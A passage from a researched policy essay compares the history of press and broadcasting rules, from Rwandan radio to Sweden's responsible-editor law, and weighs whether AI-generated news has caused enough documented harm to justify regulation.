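Radio did more documented harm in Rwanda than in any other country discussed here. In March 1992 the state station, Radio Rwanda, repeatedly broadcast a false report of a plot to murder leading Hutu, and a massacre of Tutsi followed in the Bugesera region. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a private station with close links to the president's circle, went on the air in July 1993. During the genocide of April to July 1994, its presenters encouraged listeners to kill Tutsi and sometimes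 said where to find them.

The number of deaths RTLM caused is uncertain. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages where hills blocked the station's signal with villages that could receive it, and attributed about a tenth of all participation in the violence to the broadcasts. Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed convicted killers, gave more weight to pressure from people the killers knew, but he still gave radio a part in the mass murder.

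Rwanda already had rules against incitement. It had passed a press law in 1991, and in September 1993 the radio station RTLM signed an agreement with the government promising not to incite hatred. The information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, complained to the station's managers that November and again in February 1994. They carried on because they had more powerful allies than he did, and soldiers murdered him at the start of the genocide.

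Punishment first came from outside the country. In December 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, a United Nations court, convicted two of RTLM's founders and a newspaper editor. In 2007 its appeal judges overturned several of these convictions but upheld one founder's conviction for incitement, finding that he had authority over the station's staff and had failed to stop or punish them.

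Rwanda's own new rules took longer. A 2002 press law allowed private broadcasting again, under licence and with penalties for incitement. Parliament passed further media laws in 2009 and 2013, and the 2013 law gave a body run by journalists a role in regulation. These rules are reactive, since officials have regularly cited RTLM to justify controls on the media. The government has also used its powers against critics. In 2010, four months before a presidential election, the state's media council suspended two newspapers for six months.

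### Fifteen rules side by side

The table compares the four countries with the main British and American cases. "First" means a general rule that applied to a medium at or near its start, and "later" means a reform or an additional rule. The last two columns give the verdict with and without counting harm to a government or an established church. A rule is "neither" if its makers had some other purpose, and "mixed" if they were responding to harm and to something else of similar weight.

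| Case | Medium's arrival | First documented harm | Trigger named | Date and type of rule | Verdict, state harm counted | Verdict, state harm excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, books | Printing, 1476 | Lutheran imports, 1520s | Lollard manuscripts | 1407, approval before copying (first) | Anticipatory | Neither |
| India, newspapers | 1780 | None cited | Fear of French invasion | 1799, censorship (first) | Anticipatory | Neither |
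| United States, wireless | About 1900 | Interference and a faked distress call, before 1912 | International treaty and interference | 1912, licensing (first) | Mixed | Mixed |
| Britain, broadcasting | 1920 | Interference with aircraft, 1920 | Interference in America | 1922–23, licensing and limits on news (first) | Anticipatory | Anticipatory |
| England, press | Printing, 1476 | Pamphlets of the 1640s | Seditious and false pamphlets | 1643 and 1662, licensing (later) | Reactive | Neither |
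| Britain, newspapers | 1620s | Pamphlets of the 1640s | Need for revenue | 1712, stamp duty (later) | Neither | Neither |
| India, books and newspapers | Printing, 1556 | None cited | Failure of a voluntary catalogue | 1867, registration (later) | Neither | Neither |
| India, vernacular newspapers | 1818 | Hostile articles, 1870s | The same articles | 1878, bonds and seizure (later) | Reactive | Neither |
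| Britain, newspapers | 1620s | Reports of divorce hearings, by the 1920s | The same reports | 1926, limits on court reporting (later) | Reactive | Reactive |
| United States, broadcasting | 1920 | Interference, 1922 | Interference and fear of monopoly | 1927, licensing (later) | Mixed | Mixed |
| Germany, all media | Newspapers, 1600s | Nazi propaganda, by 1933 | The same propaganda | 1945, licensing (later) | Reactive | Reactive |
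| United States, television | 1940s | Rigged quizzes, 1950s | Quiz scandal, 1959 | 1960, criminal offence (later) | Reactive | Reactive |
| Malaysia, newspapers | 1806 | Not shown | Riots of May 1969 | 1971 and 1984, licensing (later) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Rwanda, radio | State radio, 1960s | False report, 1992 | Genocide of 1994 | 2002, licensing and penalties (later) | Reactive | Reactive |
| Britain, newspapers | 1620s | Phone hacking, by 2002 | Hacking revelations, 2011 | 2013, royal charter (later) | Reactive | Reactive |

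If harm to the state counts as harm, seven of the fifteen rules are reactive, three are anticipatory, and the other five are mixed, unclear or neither. If it does not, five are reactive, one is anticipatory, and nine are in neither group.

The rules that no longer count as reactive don't count as anticipatory either, because their makers were not trying to prevent harm to the public. The English licensing laws, the Indian Act of 1878 and Wellesley's censorship all protected governments. Supporters of the view that control came first could reply that these rules still came before any documented harm to readers. Some did, but a government that censors newspapers to protect itself has not foreseen a danger to anyone else.

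Several verdicts could reasonably be different. If we accepted what Arbuthnot said, the 1878 Act would be anticipatory on the wider count, and the totals would be six and four. The German rules remain reactive on the narrower count because the Nazi press had incited hatred against people whom the regime then murdered, but the Allied manual contains more about militarism and aggression than about those victims.

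### Which account fits which rules

On the wider count, three of the four first rules for a medium are anticipatory and none is clearly reactive, while seven of the eleven later rules are reactive and none is anticipatory. This supports the view that governments first control a medium on the basis of a forecast or an older law, then tighten the rules after something goes wrong.

Part of this pattern is due to timing. A medium has had little time to cause harm when its first rule appears and much more by its fifth, so later rules would tend to follow harm even if lawmakers ignored it. The test of reasons only partly corrects for this, because lawmakers who want a new rule can usually find some past harm to cite.

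The proposition's further claim, that later reforms mostly followed scandal, is too narrow. "Scandal" describes the American quiz shows and British phone hacking, and perhaps the divorce reports of the 1920s. The other four reactive rules followed civil war in England, hostile newspapers in India, the Nazi dictatorship and a genocide. In those cases the rule-makers were reacting to a threat to political order, or to its collapse, and much less to public anger at journalists.

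The pattern is weaker on the narrower count, where only one of the four first rules is anticipatory and five of the eleven later rules are reactive. But on both counts, every clearly reactive rule is a later one. People who say that press rules always came after harm are therefore describing reforms and overlooking earlier controls.

The count can't test the third account in the same way, because a rule can follow harm and also serve its makers. Rwanda's government had an overwhelming reason to regulate radio after 1994, and it later used its powers against critics. The third account best explains the rules that drop out of the count when harm to the state is excluded. It also helps explain how long controls lasted. The Malaysian government kept annual licences for decades after the insurgency that had justified them. The Indian government repealed the 1878 Act after Gladstone, who had opposed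 it, returned to power in London and sent out a new viceroy.

None of the three accounts is true of press and broadcasting regulation as a whole. The claim that legislators usually wait for harm is least accurate for first rules, though people most often apply it to them. But the history doesn't show that acting early worked well. The clearest example of a rule made before harm occurred, the British broadcasting scheme, was based on an exaggerated report.

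### How far the comparison can be trusted

The cases are not a random sample. Twelve of the fifteen come from Britain, the United States or British India, and Malaysia inherited its system from Britain. Lawmakers in these places borrowed from one another, so three anticipatory first rules are not three independent pieces of evidence. The table also leaves out laws that loosened control, such as Sweden's act of 1766, which ended most pre-publication censorship. Another author could choose fifteen other rules and get different totals. The count is more useful for showing how much the result depends on definitions than for estimating how often regulation follows harm.

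The named trigger may also be a pretext. The Indian statement of 1867 is about library catalogues, while Darnton believes the government wanted to watch its subjects. Both explanations may be right, since officials in London and Calcutta could support the same bill for different reasons. Private papers can sometimes settle such questions, as Cabinet records did for the British inquiries, but most verdicts in the table rest on what lawmakers said in public.

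Harms that a rule prevented are missing from the record too, so anticipatory rules look unnecessary whenever they succeed. Arbuthnot claimed that the 1878 Act had stopped seditious writing without officials having to use it. If so, it was an effective deterrent. But officials would also have hardly used the Act if editors had never posed much of a threat, so its rare use can't be taken as evidence that it worked.

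Leaving out failed proposals creates the opposite error, making harm look like a more reliable cause of regulation than it is. A table of rules can't include harms after which legislators did nothing, and there were many of these. One British example is the intrusive reporting that led Calcutt to propose a tribunal, which was rejected.

Research on subjects other than news regulation suggests this gap matters. Sulitzeanu-Kenan found that severity was rarely what made British politicians appoint inquiries. In *After Disaster* (1997), the American political scientist Thomas Birkland compared political responses to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that such events could push an issue up the political agenda, but the effect depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use them. Both findings fit the American radio law of 1912, which was already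 in preparation when the *Titanic* sank.

A proper test would require listing every press and broadcasting bill in a country, including those that failed, and checking what had happened in the years before each one. It would also need a list of comparable harms that produced no bill. Harker and colleagues' search for private members' bills is a start for Britain.

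## Has automated news already done the harm that would justify rules?

Automated news is about four years old, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. When American broadcasting was that age, in 1924, stations were already interfering with one another's signals, but Congress didn't pass the Radio Act until 1927. British broadcasting was under official control from the start. Legislators therefore can't tell from age alone whether they are early or late. They also need to know whether automated news has already done documented harm in their country, because a new rule would be reactive only if it has.

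There is more evidence about errors than about exposure, and the least about damage. An error is a false or misleading statement in an article or an answer. Exposure is how many people see such material. Damage is what happens to someone as a result, such as losing a job or voting on the basis of a false story.

### Errors in assistants' answers

Chatbots did fairly well in an August 2026 test of how they handle foreign propaganda. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. They based the questions on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv. Russia had in fact shelled it, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots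 may be better than search engines*, reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

The comparison with search engines is useful because people who don't ask a chatbot often use a search engine instead. But 30 questions is a small sample, and propaganda that NewsGuard already tracks may be easier to catch than an ordinary mistake about yesterday's news. NewsGuard also licenses its data to technology companies.

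The largest study is older and less favourable. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and published the results as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The organisers took the questions from real searches and did not try to trick the assistants. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

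They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common fault was sourcing, which included citing a page that did not support the claim and giving no direct source, so the figure is not the share of answers that were false. The table separates sourcing from factual accuracy, using the counts in the study's appendix.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual inaccuracy |
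|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall score but the fewest serious factual errors. Across all four assistants, about 17 per cent of answers contained a significant inaccuracy, or 20 per cent including misquotation. That is still a lot for questions people commonly ask. Poor sourcing can also mislead on its own. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as fact and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information.

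The graders worked for broadcasters that compete with these assistants for audiences, although project teams checked the evidence for every problem the graders marked as significant. A bigger weakness is that nobody graded ordinary news articles in the same way, so the study can't show whether the assistants were worse than a hurried reporter. The results may also make the assistants look better than they are, because the organisers had to choose the questions well in advance and included few stories that were still developing.

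The figures are also out of date. OpenAI had already replaced the free model behind ChatGPT by the time the study came out. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen quickly, from 51 per cent in its first study to 37 per cent in this one. The EBU (2025) wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that it was still citing the 2025 numbers in July 2026.

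### Counting sites and machine-written articles

The highest count of machine-written news sites comes from France. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the technology news site Next, began receiving alerts in early 2024 about news sites he had never heard of, and found that their reporters did not exist. Many of the sites' articles were translations or paraphrases of other outlets' work. Waugh (2025), in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, reports that Manach had found more than 4,000 sites by July 2025, most of them in French. A year later he had found more than 15,000. Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that fewer than 300 operators run most of them. Most of these operators are specialists in search rankings who want advertising revenue or sell links to other sites.

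NewsGuard's worldwide total of 3,006 is only a fifth of Manach's, which shows how much these counts depend on definitions and on how hard people look. In April 2023, NewsGuard's analysts found 49 sites by searching for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. That method would mostly catch careless operators. NewsGuard now uses detection software from Pangram Labs, and analysts check the results. The rise from 49 to 3,006 therefore reflects better detection as well as more sites.

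NewsGuard (2026) sells its list to advertisers who want to avoid such sites, so it gains if they see the problem as large and growing. It estimates that 300 to 500 new sites appear each month. The news publisher Next competes with the sites Manach counts. Both counts may still be accurate, but neither shows whether a person read the articles before publication.

Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) looked for machine-written text in established newspapers, using a detector from Pangram, a company that two of them run. They tested 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025, and classed roughly 9 per cent as wholly or partly machine-written. When they checked 100 of the flagged articles by hand, only five disclosed the use of AI.

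The tenfold rise that Ansari and colleagues reported in local opinion pages comes from earlier data, which end in November 2024. They first tested their three detectors on about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from before ChatGPT existed, and the weakest classified 97 per cent correctly. A tenfold rise from almost nothing can still be a small share. Some of the broadcast items the detectors flagged were weather forecasts and subscription advertisements, which stations may have been producing from templates for years. A machine-written article is not necessarily wrong, so these studies measure how widespread automation is, not how much harm it does.

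### How many people see it

Exposure to AI-generated news is large in at least one country, France. *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), by GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next, measured visits to 232 news sites with mostly AI-generated content. It covered sites that had ranked among the thousand most prominent in Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, or that Microsoft's MSN portal had recommended. In April 2026 these sites had 23 million visitors, almost 40 per cent of the French population, up from 15.7 million the previous October. Google sent them more than 60 per cent of their traffic and Meta 17 per cent.

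A visitor counted in these figures may have opened one page and left. Visitors spent less time per page than on traditional news sites and viewed a third as many pages. Most were over 50. GESTE is a trade association of online publishers, which lose readers to these sites, but Médiamétrie is the company that normally measures French audiences.

Assistants are also reaching more people. Ten per cent of respondents to the Reuters Institute's international survey used chatbots for news in 2026, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. An Ofcom survey described in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) put the figure in Britain at one in five, although the two surveys may define use differently.

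### Three incidents

In October 2026 NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the US House of Representatives. In 19 answers, about half the total, ChatGPT cited sites that looked like local newspapers but existed to promote Democratic candidates. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, whose 16 stories were all about McCann. The *Beacon* was one of ten such sites, each devoted to one candidate, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR could not find out who ran them.

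People may have written every word in the *Beacon*, but ChatGPT's answer was automated news, and it presented campaign material as local reporting. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so the problem could have been prevented. No evidence shows whether any voter saw such an answer and acted on it.

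In the same month OpenAI described an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to support seven invented journalists. One of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's records showed that his account was based in Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. The operation also generated comments on social media. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that these seemed to attract little attention.

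This operation placed its articles in small and medium-sized outlets covering international affairs, so it did not need an automated news publisher. Those outlets could have checked who their contributors were. A rule that applied only to sites without human editors would not have covered the operation.

The third incident involved a large company. In December 2024 Apple's software combined several BBC notifications into one summary, which falsely told iPhone users that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The summary appeared under the BBC's name, and the BBC complained. After more false summaries, Apple suspended the feature for news apps in January 2025, about five weeks after the Mangione summary, without an order from any regulator.

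### What damage anyone has shown

Evidence of damage is scarce in all three incidents and in NewsGuard's examples. A site called News 24 falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of the singer Bad Bunny. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor, and NewsGuard does not report that the company lost any sales. Another site falsely claimed that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine, and Russian state media repeated the story. It spread widely, but that doesn't show whether it harmed the senators or anyone who believed it. Lawsuits over chatbots' false statements do allege damage to particular people, but few have been filed.

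Harm to news publishers is easier to measure, though its cause is uncertain. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) tracked visits to 30 newspaper sites. Traffic fell moderately in the 18 months after ChatGPT's release, while referrals from search held steady. Both direct visits and search referrals fell after Google introduced AI summaries in May 2024. But Google also changed its ranking system that August, so the summaries may not have caused the whole decline. Zhao and Berman found no drop in advertisements for editorial jobs relative to other roles. If newspapers close for lack of readers, the public will lose reporting that nobody else does, but such closures are still a forecast.

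There seems to be no study of automated news comparable to Yanagizawa-Drott's village-by-village study of Rwandan radio, which he published in 2014, twenty years after the genocide. None of the fifteen rules compared earlier rested on evidence that strong, so it would be unreasonable to demand it before regulating AI-generated news.

The American quiz-show scandal offers a more realistic standard. Congress made rigging a crime because producers had deceived viewers, and it did not require proof that any viewer had lost money. By that standard, automated news has already done harm in the United States and France, where sites have published articles under the names of reporters who do not exist. A rule against invented reporters in either country would therefore be reactive. Nobody has shown that automated news has swung an election, so a rule meant to prevent that would be anticipatory.

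### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses have invested in it and people have organised their lives around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

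American radio shows both halves of the dilemma. In early 1922 Hoover could only guess how people would use it. By 1927 the Federal Radio Commission knew the broadcasting band was overcrowded, but listeners' existing receivers had become a reason not to widen it.

British radio shows that rules can become entrenched as well. Kellaway acted while broadcasting was easy to shape, but his restriction on advertising outlasted the reasons for it. Acting early may therefore keep a technology from becoming entrenched but leave a law that is hard to change. The government did repeal India's Vernacular Press Act after four years, but that took a change of government in London.

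The dilemma may be less severe for assistants than it was for radio. Apple could switch off its news summaries for every user at once, whereas nobody could have altered every receiver in America. But companies can't reverse every effect of their software. If people stop visiting news sites and those sites close, correcting an assistant's errors won't bring the reporters back.

### Acting now or waiting

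In their foreword to the EBU study, Pete Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, and Jean Philip De Tender of the EBU argue for acting now. They argue that errors are systemic because they occurred in every language and assistant tested. Readers are also poorly placed to protect themselves, because many trust AI summaries. In a separate BBC survey, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. Archer and De Tender want AI companies to publish their error rates by language and country. They would prefer the industry to fix the problem, but say regulators should "urgently consider" how to improve news in assistants.

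Their best argument is that a reader who knows a source is unreliable can check it, but one who trusts it completely probably won't. They also point to harm to news organisations, citing the 42 per cent of adults who said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. But people may not react as they predict.

They also have an interest in the outcome. They propose, among other things, that regulators look at how prominently assistants display public broadcasters' own content. The newspapers and news agencies that asked for limits on broadcast news in 1922 were also protecting themselves from a new competitor. A prominence rule would go further than the study's evidence supports, because the study did not test whether assistants that relied more on public broadcasters made fewer mistakes. The demand for published error rates follows more directly from the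 study's findings.

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* makes the case for waiting. He argues that rules written for a particular technology tend to protect established firms and soon become outdated. On his view, waiting does not leave victims unprotected, because general legal principles, such as those on negligence and fraud, already apply and can adapt to new technologies. Even the EBU partly agrees, since it has asked European regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and media pluralism.

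Some of the history supports him. In 1959, American officials concluded that regulators probably already had the power to stop most deceptive practices in broadcasting. The English printing decrees gave the Stationers lasting protection from competitors. In 1922, another year of American experience would have given the Post Office a more accurate picture.

But existing law only works if somebody enforces it. Hacking voicemail was a crime in Britain when journalists at the *News of the World* did it. A court jailed one of the paper's reporters in 2007, yet the police left most of the evidence unexamined until public pressure grew. Rwanda had a press law and a signed agreement with RTLM, and the minister who tried to enforce them was murdered. Automated news adds a more basic difficulty, because enforcement needs an identifiable defendant. NPR could not identify who ran the *Kalamazoo Beacon*,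 and Payne had similar trouble with the *South Florida Standard*.

Rwanda also shows that waiting for harm before regulating can be dangerous when the harm is sudden and irreversible. There was a warning in 1992, two years before the genocide, when a false report on Radio Rwanda preceded a massacre. No incident involving automated news comes close to that. Most known errors resemble Apple's false summary, which people noticed and the company could correct, and waiting to regulate errors like that carries fairly little risk. The risk is greater during an election or an outbreak of violence, when a correction may come too late to help.

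Collingridge advised decision-makers to choose policies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily, rather than stake everything on a forecast. A duty to publish error rates would meet that test, since a government could drop it without dismantling an industry. A licensing system would be harder to undo, as the Malaysian case suggests.

Waiting also has little value unless someone collects evidence in the meantime. In July 2026 a report by the French Senate (2026) recommended creating an independent observatory of disinformation before the next presidential election, with researchers and civil society groups supplying the information. It would cover domestic manipulation in general, not automated news specifically. Such a body could give French legislators the dated, local record of incidents that British officials lacked in 1922. To show harm, it would also have to find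 out what happened to the people whom false stories named or misled, because existing counts cover only sites and visitors.

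## Could a named editor answer for text that no person wrote?

NPR could not find out who ran the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, and the *South Florida Standard* listed an editor-in-chief who did not exist. Neither could lawfully be printed that way in Sweden, where a printed newspaper must have a responsible editor, a named person who answers in court for everything it prints. The editor's liability has never depended on having written or read the text, so legislators could in principle extend it to news written by software.

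### A sealed envelope

The Swedish rule began as protection for printers. Nordin (2025), in *An indispensable means in a free state*, describes what could happen to them without it. In 1759 Peter Forsskål, a young philosopher at Uppsala, published an eight-page pamphlet on civil liberty. The censor had approved it, but a government court questioned the author, the censor and the printer one by one. The court could not find a law that Forsskål had broken, and a search recovered only 79 of the 500 copies.

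Six years later a parliamentary committee began drafting a press law, and at its last meeting, on 18 July 1766, it settled who would answer for an unlawful publication. Only the author would be liable, unless the printer could not or would not name the author, in which case the printer would be liable instead. To protect anonymous writers, the printer kept the name in a sealed envelope, which nobody could open except during a legal investigation. Nordin explains that the committee did not want fear of prosecution to turn printers into gatekeepers.

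The Freedom of the Press Act of 1766 also ended censorship before publication, except in theology, and opened official records to the public. Recorded titles rose from about 450 a year to more than 850 between 1767 and 1772, then fell back after King Gustav III seized power. The liability rule cannot account for all of the increase, but it was part of a law meant to get more into print.

Newspapers needed a different arrangement because they have many contributors. A revised press law of 1812 required anyone who wanted to publish one to give their name and obtain a certificate. It also let the government close a newspaper without a trial. Lars Johan Hierta, who founded the newspaper *Aftonbladet* in 1830, got round this by keeping certificates ready in other people's names and reissuing the paper under slightly different titles. Parliament abolished the government's power to close newspapers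 in the 1840s but kept the requirement for a responsible editor.

Under the Swedish system, reporters can write freely because the editor answers for their articles and faces any punishment. When software writes the article, there is no reporter to protect, and the rule could mainly benefit the company that built the software. If legislators copied the Swedish rule in full, a site's editor would be liable for a false story, but the model's developer would not.

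### Who may serve, and what the editor controls

The current Swedish law, *The Freedom of the Press Act* (1949), requires the owner of a periodical to appoint its responsible editor. The editor must be an adult living in Sweden who is not bankrupt and has no court-appointed administrator. A company can own a newspaper but cannot be its editor. PRV's *Responsible editor*, guidance from the office that registers editors, lists the required documents, including a population registration certificate and proof that the editor is not under a trustee. Sofia Delgado, the South Florida Standard's invented editor, would have failed at this stage.

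The editor has the power to supervise publication and decide the contents, so that nothing can appear against the editor's will. Any restriction on this power is void. An owner therefore cannot hire an editor on condition that the editor does not interfere with certain articles. The editor may appoint deputies and transfer the powers to one of them, and whoever holds those powers must be named in each issue.

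Nobody may publish a periodical until the registering office has issued a certificate, which lasts ten years. The office can refuse one if the owner has not named an editor or if readers could easily confuse the title with an existing one, but it has no authority over content. It can withdraw the certificate if the editor's post falls vacant and the owner does not fill it immediately. Publishing without a certificate normally leads to a fine, but it can lead to up to a year in prison if a court has found the contents criminal.

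Under the Act's chapter on liability, a prosecutor can charge only the responsible editor over what a periodical prints. The court treats the editor as having known the contents and agreed to publish them, so editors cannot defend themselves by saying that somebody else approved the page. They can still defend the article itself. In a defamation case, for example, they can argue that publication was justifiable and that the statement was either true or made on reasonable grounds. An automated site would struggle to show reasonable grounds, because nobody may have looked for any before the software produced the claim.

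If the editor was not qualified, held the post only for show or plainly could not exercise an editor's powers, liability passes to the owner. If nobody can identify the owner, it passes to the printer, and after that to whoever distributed the paper. A person seeking damages can also sue the owner from the start, which helps if the editor has no money.

For a website, the nearest equivalents of the printer and distributor are the hosting company and the services that send readers to it. Google, which supplied most of the traffic to the French sites in the Médiamétrie study, is much easier to find than their operators. But if Google answered for every site whose owner could not be found, it would have a strong reason to drop small or unfamiliar publishers, including honest ones. The committee of 1766 had the same worry about printers. EU law currently does not generally hold hosting companies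 liable for illegal content until they know about it.

### Certificates for websites

Sweden extended the system to broadcasting and online media through a second constitutional law, passed in 1991. The system automatically covers the websites of established newspapers and broadcasters. Since 2003, other sites have been able to join by naming a responsible editor and obtaining a certificate.

They have a good reason to apply, because a certificate gives what they publish constitutional protection and has shielded some sites from data protection law. Lexbase, which opened in 2014, used a certificate to run a service that let anyone search for people involved in criminal cases. It had a responsible editor, although its product was closer to a database than a newspaper. The Swedish constitution now allows parliament to restrict searchable collections of sensitive personal data. An operator of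 machine-written sites could likewise register an editor for the legal benefits without changing how it produced articles.

The voluntary scheme covers databases whose contents only the operator can change. A site that stores finished articles could meet that condition even if software wrote all of them. An assistant fits the condition badly, because its answer does not exist until the user types something and depends partly on what the user typed.

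French law has a similar difficulty. Under a 1982 law, the publication director of a broadcaster or website is the main offender only if the operator recorded the message before it reached the public. In a live broadcast, responsibility falls first on the speaker. An AI assistant's answer is like live speech in that nobody can inspect it beforehand, but it has no human speaker to prosecute.

### Men hired to go to prison

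French and German newspapers could satisfy the legal requirement to name an editor without giving that person any control. French newspapers had to have a responsible editor from 1819, and some hired a straw man to take the punishment. In 1828 the legislature tried to stop this by requiring the *gérant*, or responsible manager, to have money in the business and sign each issue. The press law of 1881 kept the *gérant* first in line for prosecution, followed by the author, the printer and the seller, but straw men remained a problem. In 1944 the new government required the head of the publishing business to serve as publication director, so that the person in charge would answer to the court.

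Germany's Imperial Press Act of 1874 required every periodical to name a responsible editor, whom the courts presumed guilty of any offence in its pages. Socialist and Catholic newspapers, which were frequently prosecuted at the time, appointed someone they could spare, and the real editors kept working while he served his sentence. Germans called this straw man a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", because his job was to sit in prison. German state press laws still require a responsible editor, and they generally exclude anyone prosecutors cannot freely pursue, such as a member of parliament with immunity.

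The sitting editors deserve some sympathy, since many went to prison for articles that a freer country would have allowed. But their history gives little reason to expect that putting a name on a website will make its articles more accurate, because punishing these editors did not change what the newspapers printed.

A sitting editor would be even easier to find for automated news. The Swedish Act does not limit how many periodicals one person may edit. Most of the French sites that Manach found belong to a small group of operators, and an operator with fifty sites could name the same employee as editor of all of them.

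### Ten thousand items a day

Suppose a site publishes 10,000 items a day and its editor wants someone to spend two minutes reading each one. That takes 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours, which is a day's work for 42 people on eight-hour shifts. To cover seven days a week, with each person working five, the site would need about 59 people. At $30 an hour, the reading would cost about $10,000 a day, or a dollar an item.

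Two minutes is enough to read about 500 words, but not to check them. A reader might notice that a story contradicted itself, but would have to look up the Super Bowl's sponsors to discover that Coca-Cola was not one of them. The table shows how the work changes if checking an item takes ten minutes.

| What the editors do each day | Items | Hours | Editors on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
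| Read everything for two minutes | 10,000 | 333 | 42 |
| Check everything for ten minutes | 10,000 | 1,667 | 209 |
| Check only items about named people, assuming one in five | 2,000 | 333 | 42 |
| Check a random 5 per cent | 500 | 83 | 11 |

The site could therefore check every item about a named person for the same price as skimming everything. That would probably prevent more harm, since a false accusation usually does more damage than a mistake in a weather report. Random checks are cheaper, but they would miss about 95 per cent of the errors. The editor could use random checks to learn how common errors are and whether a change to the software has reduced them.

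Most automated sites are much smaller than this one. An operator with fifty sites the size of the South Florida Standard would publish about 150 stories a day, which would take five hours to read. A duty to read everything would therefore cost many operators one salary. Some would close because their articles earn too little to cover that salary, even though one person could do the reading.

For an AI assistant, such a duty would amount to a ban on answering questions about the news. If an assistant gave ten million such answers a day, more than 41,000 people would be needed to read each one for two minutes, and users would have to wait for that reading before they got an answer. Legislators who want a ban would do better to propose one explicitly.

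### Liability without reading

An editor who cannot read everything can still reduce the number of harmful articles. Swedish editors have power over the whole publication. The editor of an automated site could use the same power to stop the software from writing crime stories, hold back any item that accuses a named person, require a source link for every claim, or publish 1,000 items instead of 10,000.

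In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell argued that people who pay for harm only when they were careless will take reasonable care but have little reason to do less of a risky activity. Under strict liability, publishers also have a reason to publish less, because they might have to pay for harm from any additional item even if they were careful.

The size of the effect depends on how often victims sue. Suppose one item in 10,000 seriously defames someone, which would be one person a day at this site. If one in a hundred of those people sued and won $20,000, the site would pay about $73,000 a year. Paying people to read each item for two minutes would cost $3.65 million a year. The operator would rather pay damages than hire readers, but might well spend a few thousand dollars on a filter for names and accusations. These figures are invented, and a large award or a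 prison sentence would change the result, but they show why liability might improve the software long before it led the operator to have a person check each article.

No study seems to have tested whether having a responsible editor who reads nothing makes a publication more accurate. Some of the history suggests that people respond to a threat even when enforcement is weak. Nordin finds that Swedish censorship before 1766 worked mainly because authors censored themselves, and that when one went too far, a warning was usually enough to make him repent. A warning failed with Forsskål because he refused to be frightened. But self-censorship also removes things that readers ought to see. The editor of an automated site might respond to the risk of prosecution by dropping politics and keeping safer material, such as horoscopes.

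The sitting editors show that the threat of liability works only if it falls on someone who can change the system and has something to lose. Sweden's rule that a sham appointment makes the owner liable is a useful safeguard, but a court might struggle to apply it to an automated site. An editor who never reads the articles is not necessarily a sham, because Swedish law has never required editors to read everything. The better argument would be that nobody could exercise an editor's powers over 10,000 items a day. A court that accepted this argument could hold the owner liable without proof that the appointment was dishonest.

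### Europe's exemption for reviewed text

Legislators can also use human review to decide which articles need a label, as the EU's AI Act does. Article 50(4) requires anyone who uses an AI system professionally to label text it generated or altered if they publish that text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if it has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises in fighting crime are also exempt.

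Under the Act's timetable, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. In December 2025, the European Commission published a first draft of a voluntary labelling code to help publishers comply.

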